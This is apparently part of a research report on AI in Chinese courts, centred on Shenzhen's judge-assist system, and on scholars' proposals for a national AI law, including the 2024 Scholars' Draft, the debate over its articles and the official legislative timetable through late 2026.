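Shenzhen's courts have tried the division of labour on a large scale. The city's intermediate court, rather than the School, developed the system with a Chinese AI company and assigned eleven judges to the project full time. It went into service on 28 June 2024 and had assisted in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The developers adapted a large language model using statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and material from 法答网, the service promoted to SWUPL's students.

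In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe a process in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This order is meant to keep judges from deferring to the AI, since they don't start from a verdict it proposed. But the system can also summarise the facts, identify the disputed issues and suggest questions for the hearing before the judge decides. If its summary left out the borrower's 20,000 yuan transfer, a judge who relied on it could make the wrong initial decision.

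A judge who has to write out the reasons for a decision sometimes finds that they don't justify it, and changes the decision. A model that drafts orderly arguments for whatever the judge has decided may remove that check. Liu Zhuang of the University of Hong Kong, one of the two researchers, calls this the "echo of bias". He told 第一财经 that there is not yet enough evidence for it, and he considers the system's risks small compared with its benefits. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing how often higher courts overturn similar judgments written with and without AI.

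The figure of 600,000 cases measures use, not quality, so it can't settle the matter. It does weaken the earlier argument of Zuo Weimin of Sichuan University, in *热与冷*, that legal AI was "hot" in Chinese policy and scholarship but "cold" in its practical effect in the courts. AI is now part of ordinary work in Shenzhen's courts, though some judges who specialise in small loans see little use for it because their cases rarely need complex reasoning. *深圳司法AI智能成为全球标杆样板* (小莉帮忙, 2026) reported that Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law called the Shenzhen courts' AI a global benchmark when their white paper came out in September 2026, but this was an expert's endorsement at a launch, not a measurement of quality.

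Liu Zhuang says that the system very rarely invents law because it looks up statutes in an authoritative database as it drafts. Judges have also told him that invented law is rare, but the lookup doesn't stop the model from misreading a witness statement. Liu wants courts to publish all their judgments to maintain public trust. They put 19.2 million online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025. Publishing more would help outsiders look for bias, but they would also need to know which passages AI had drafted.

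### Who is responsible for the ruling

The Supreme People's Court's main safeguard is to hold the judge responsible. Its December 2022 guidance on AI in the courts (separate from its 2026 Opinions on AI disputes) allows AI output only as a reference and forbids AI to replace the judge. Other rules make judges responsible for life for the quality of the cases they handle, within the limits of their duties. The Court's leaders have repeatedly stressed the judge's role. Yoo (2025) reported in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* that Judge Liu Guixiang listed bias, opacity and privacy leaks among the risks and insisted that people make the final decisions. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that the Court's president, Zhang Jun, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness.

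The Court is still expanding its use of AI. It introduced its own legal language model in November 2024 (Sprick 2026, *AI for China's Courts*). It has also added Shenzhen's system to its national case-handling platform, with a trial in 23 courts before a full rollout.

Judges have a reason to check drafts because they are responsible for them, but they may not have the time. Shenzhen built its system partly because its judges had too many cases, and careful checking uses up some of the hours saved. Liu Zhuang expects judges to go on deciding first for at least ten years, partly because AI can't yet judge facts. That reason may not hold, because AI is improving quickly. His other reason, that the law holds the judge responsible, doesn't depend on what AI can do.

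"Assist only" is also a vague instruction, since it covers both typing a transcript and drafting a ruling. Cao Zhixun of Peking University argues in *民事程序正义的中国图景重绘* (2026) that the principle needs more detail to prepare for advanced uses of AI judges. It could, for example, require human judges to read the original evidence on every disputed fact and to record their decision before asking the system for reasons.

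## The scholars' part in the debate over a Chinese AI law

The rule that AI may only assist judges comes from the Supreme People's Court, because China has no statute on AI. Since 2023, several groups of Chinese scholars have drafted AI laws, hoping that legislators will use them. Zheng Zhifeng of SWUPL belonged to one of these groups, and SWUPL's president, Lin Wei (林维), has spoken about what AI legislation should do. The published texts list both men under SWUPL and do not mention the School.

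### How academics try to influence a law

The most visible way for scholars to take part in the debate is to publish a complete bill. Legislators can ignore it, but it shows how the parts of a law might fit together and gives critics something specific to criticize. A ministry can also commission a scholar to advise it while it drafts the official bill. This advice may have more effect because it comes early, but it is often confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it was used.

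Once officials publish a draft, anyone can comment on it. Academics can also supply arguments to delegates, who can raise a subject at the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. At the 2026 session, Li Shiliang, who heads Sichuan's lawyers' association, proposed steady progress on AI legislation, according to *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) in 检察日报, the prosecutors' newspaper. Academics also write in the official press, as Shi Jianzhong, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, did in 法治日报 in December 2025. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported that his article had revived the debate about how to regulate AI.

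All of this shows that the scholars took part in the debate. It is much harder to prove that they changed a legal text. That would take a statement from the official drafters, or wording that appeared first in a scholar's proposal and later in the rule. Similar provisions can be misleading. For example, in March 2024 the Scholars' Draft proposed invisible labels on AI output, plus visible ones where the public might be confused, and national rules in force since September 2025 require both kinds. But official technical guidance had already distinguished visible from invisible labels in 2023, so the scholars and the officials may both have drawn on that guidance.

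### The Scholars' Draft

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full bill of 96 articles in nine chapters. A law institute in Shanghai posted it on WeChat on 16 March 2024. CSET's English translation introduces it as a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI law, which makes it sound more official than it was.

The drafting group had seven members. Six were legal academics from different universities, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, whose name comes first, and Zheng, who is listed only as a professor at SWUPL. The seventh, Cheng Ying, was an engineer at a government-backed telecommunications institute. The text doesn't show who wrote which articles. Zheng's own papers from that year list him under other units of SWUPL, so this evidence links the draft to the university but doesn't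 show that he belonged to the School.

After the general principles, the longest chapter is about promoting AI. Article 16 would have the state provide public computing power and make it available to small companies. Article 29 would offer tax credits and have government buyers prefer safe and reliable AI. Under Article 24, developers could train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided that the use differs from the material's original purpose, doesn't interfere with its normal use and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. They would also have to mark the source conspicuously, which seems very hard to do for a model trained on much of the internet.

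Article 95 goes further and exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law. That is a big exemption in China, whose open-source models had 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American models, as 凤凰网 reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The 2026 Supreme Court Opinions are more cautious and allow courts to excuse developers of free open-source code who have publicly explained its functions and risks, according to 新京报's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026).

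The strictest duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general models on which other products are built) above a certain size. Other laws could add more types. Read literally, Article 95 would exempt even a very powerful foundation model from these duties if its maker gave it away.

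Under Articles 58 and 59 of the Draft, existing departments, rather than a new regulator, would each supervise AI in their own field, and a national mechanism would coordinate them. The departments could inspect records and premises, seize equipment used illegally and spot-check critical AI. Article 66 provides for supervised trials in which selected companies could get easier entry conditions or reduced liability.

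The Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, is more centralised. Its first version, from August 2023, proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky AI that companies would need a licence to develop or provide. Under Article 49 of the Scholars' Draft, companies need a licence only where laws and regulations separately require one, and providers of critical AI have to register.

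A company that broke the law would first have to correct the problem and give up its illegal income. If it refused, Article 82 would allow a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the limit would rise to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, and the authorities could close the business. Managers could face fines of up to 1 million yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts. Article 93 would let the authorities reduce or waive administrative penalties for companies that run an effective compliance system and cooperate.

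### A diagnosis model under the Draft

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that looks for tumours in lung scans. The model would probably count as critical AI, because a missed tumour can cost a life. These would be the company's main duties:

| When | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess bias, risks, ethics review and safeguards, and keep the report for at least three years | 42 |
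| Before launch | Obtain any licence the law requires | 49 |
| After official notice that the model is critical | Register within seven working days | 53 |
| Throughout | Maintain a security unit and name the person responsible | 52 |
| Every year | Carry out at least one risk assessment, fix the problems and report to the authorities | 54 |
| During use | Tell users about security risks and allow effective human supervision | 55 |
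| After a security incident | Start the emergency plan, limit the damage and report | 56 |

The hospital would need its own medical licences, and Article 72 would let doctors use the model's result only as a reference. A patient seriously affected by the result could ask the company for an explanation, and could refuse a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human involvement. It is less clear whether the patient would have the right to know the model's limitations, because Article 33 gives that right to "users", and the user here seems to be the hospital.

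If the model misses a tumour and the patient sues the company, Article 85 presumes that the company was at fault, whereas under the 2026 Supreme Court Opinions the patient would have to prove it. A patient suing the hospital would have to prove the hospital's fault under Article 86. Article 88 allows a product liability claim against the producer and seller if the model was defective. Article 91 lets the patient claim directly from an insurer, but there may not be one because Article 26 only encourages insurance. Article 89 adds punitive damages in grave cases if the company knew of a serious safety risk and did nothing.

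The Draft's presumption of fault falls short of the strict liability that Zheng proposed for high-risk AI in his 2024 papers, and is the rule he wanted for limited-risk AI. He may have compromised with his co-authors or held a different view when the group was drafting, so his name on the Draft doesn't mean that every article reflects his position.

Article 85 makes the provider of an ordinary AI liable if it fails in its duties under the law. Article 87 covers people who use an AI service to harm others, for example by generating a fake nude picture of a colleague. The victim can notify the provider, which shares liability for any further damage if it doesn't act in time. The provider is also liable if it knew or should have known about the misuse and did nothing.

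SWUPL's scholars do not all agree on AI liability. Pan Jingui, a professor in its Law School, doubts that this kind of protection suits generative AI. Pan told 检察日报 that developers help shape the output by choosing the training data, designing the model and filtering its answers, so the old exemption for internet platforms is hard to apply directly. This criticism is weaker when a user deliberately tricks the model than when the model defames someone without any prompting.

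### One law or separate rules

China has ministry rules on particular technologies, in addition to the general statutes that courts apply to AI. Supporters of a comprehensive law think this leaves gaps where a risk falls under several ministries. Ministry rules also have limited force in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, gave 检察日报 the example of the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require developers to respect copyright. A judge can use them to decide how careful a developer should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for finding infringement. That is a good argument for a statute, although amending the Copyright Law would solve this problem without a general AI law.

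Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, wants a "Basic AI Law" soon. *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (中国科学报, 2026) reported his view that AI now acts in the real world as well as processing information. He wants rules on how AI agents identify themselves, what they are permitted to do, and how people record and control their actions. Because agents can trade, sign up for services and run equipment, separate rules for each sector could easily treat the same agent differently.

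Zhi Zhenfeng thinks it is too early for a comprehensive AI law. He works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which produced the Model AI Law, so its researchers don't all agree either. He told 法治日报 in July 2026 that China should keep making rules field by field and write a unified law once it has enough experience. He thinks AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles.

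Parts of the Scholars' Draft support him. Article 50 makes a foundation model critical at "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use, but doesn't set the level. Article 61 leaves the grading standards to government departments. A developer could not tell from the law whether its model was covered. The drafters could answer that any number chosen in 2024 would soon have been out of date, and that other articles are quite specific, such as the one setting a seven-day deadline for registration.

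Zhi's own test for when to legislate is also vague. He would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well current regulation works. Because AI changes so fast, somebody could always argue that legislators don't yet understand it well enough.

Dai Xin of Peking University takes a position between the two. He told 法治日报 that the law should focus on a framework that sets out which values and interests the industry must consider, who decides each kind of question, and by what procedure. Detailed standards could then change without a new statute.

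Lin Wei's public statements are compatible with any of these approaches. In August 2024 he told 中国青年报, in *专访西南政法大学校长林维* (2024), that countries should learn from the leaders in AI and adopt laws and policies more favourable to domestic innovation, which suggests light regulation. At a forum in June 2025 he said that highly intelligent systems urgently require new norms of behaviour, new kinds of legal relationship and new ways to assign responsibility, according to BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governan* (2025). That implies a good deal of new law, but neither account reports him choosing between one statute and several.

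Local governments are experimenting with both promoting and regulating AI. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022. In 2026 Jiangsu province and cities including Nanjing, Suzhou and Xiamen began formal review of their own bills, and Hangzhou and Guangdong asked for public comments on theirs, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望. Hangzhou's bill would require algorithm providers to assess fairness and explain their systems' basic principles and limits. Zhang Linghan, of the Scholars' Draft, told the magazine that such bills test approaches for national law, and Zhi also sees local experiments as preparation for a unified statute. The two mainly disagree about when to write it. Local lawmakers and experts told 瞭望 that some questions still need national rules, including who is responsible for harm done by AI. They wanted the law to state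 first that AI has no legal personhood.

Scholars are still drafting new bills. In October 2026 four Zhejiang University institutes published version 1.0 of a bill. Academics told Caixin that it has specific provisions to protect users and also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The maker of the lung-scan model could make similar complaints about the Scholars' Draft.

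### The official timetable

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes. The 2025 plan instead referred to "advancing legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". Wu Shenkuo of Beijing Normal University took this as a sign that a national framework was moving ahead quickly, according to the university's law school. The new wording suggests the opposite, since the earlier plans named a specific bill and "legislation" could mean several smaller rules.

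The 2026 plans, published on 11 May, returned to the idea of a broader law. 法治日报 quoted the State Council's promise to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee was less definite, telling the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed.

Officials have since repeated the promise several times. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI Law, as IT之家 reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation. According to Caixin, Wang also promised faster rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so the government intends to pursue a general law and separate rules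 at the same time. 凤凰网 added that companies would get transition periods, compliance guidance and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials like those in Article 66 of the Scholars' Draft. Sandboxes were already in the national five-year plan, so here too the overlap is weak evidence of the scholars' influence.

No AI bill followed immediately. On 4 November the Standing Committee's leaders heard reports on several bills and sent revised drafts to the committee for review. 新华网's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) mentions bills on water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption, among others. The only item about AI was the ratification of a treaty to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

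The newest step came on 26 November, when the National Data Administration published draft guidance with twelve measures on data for AI and invited public comment, according to 新华网's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). The guidance would apply China's system of data property rights to AI, encourage companies to pay for data and clarify who is responsible when data changes hands. It is one of the separate rules Wang described, rather than a draft of the AI law. Its support for payment differs in emphasis from Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft, which would let developers use much copyrighted material for free.

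No proposal by the School's scholars is confirmed to have been adopted in a national or Chongqing rule, though some may have been. The Scholars' Draft is inconclusive because there is no official AI bill to compare it with, and its list of drafters names SWUPL rather than the School. For Chongqing, the best evidence would be a dated proposal from the School and successive drafts of a local rule showing that the proposal's wording was added.
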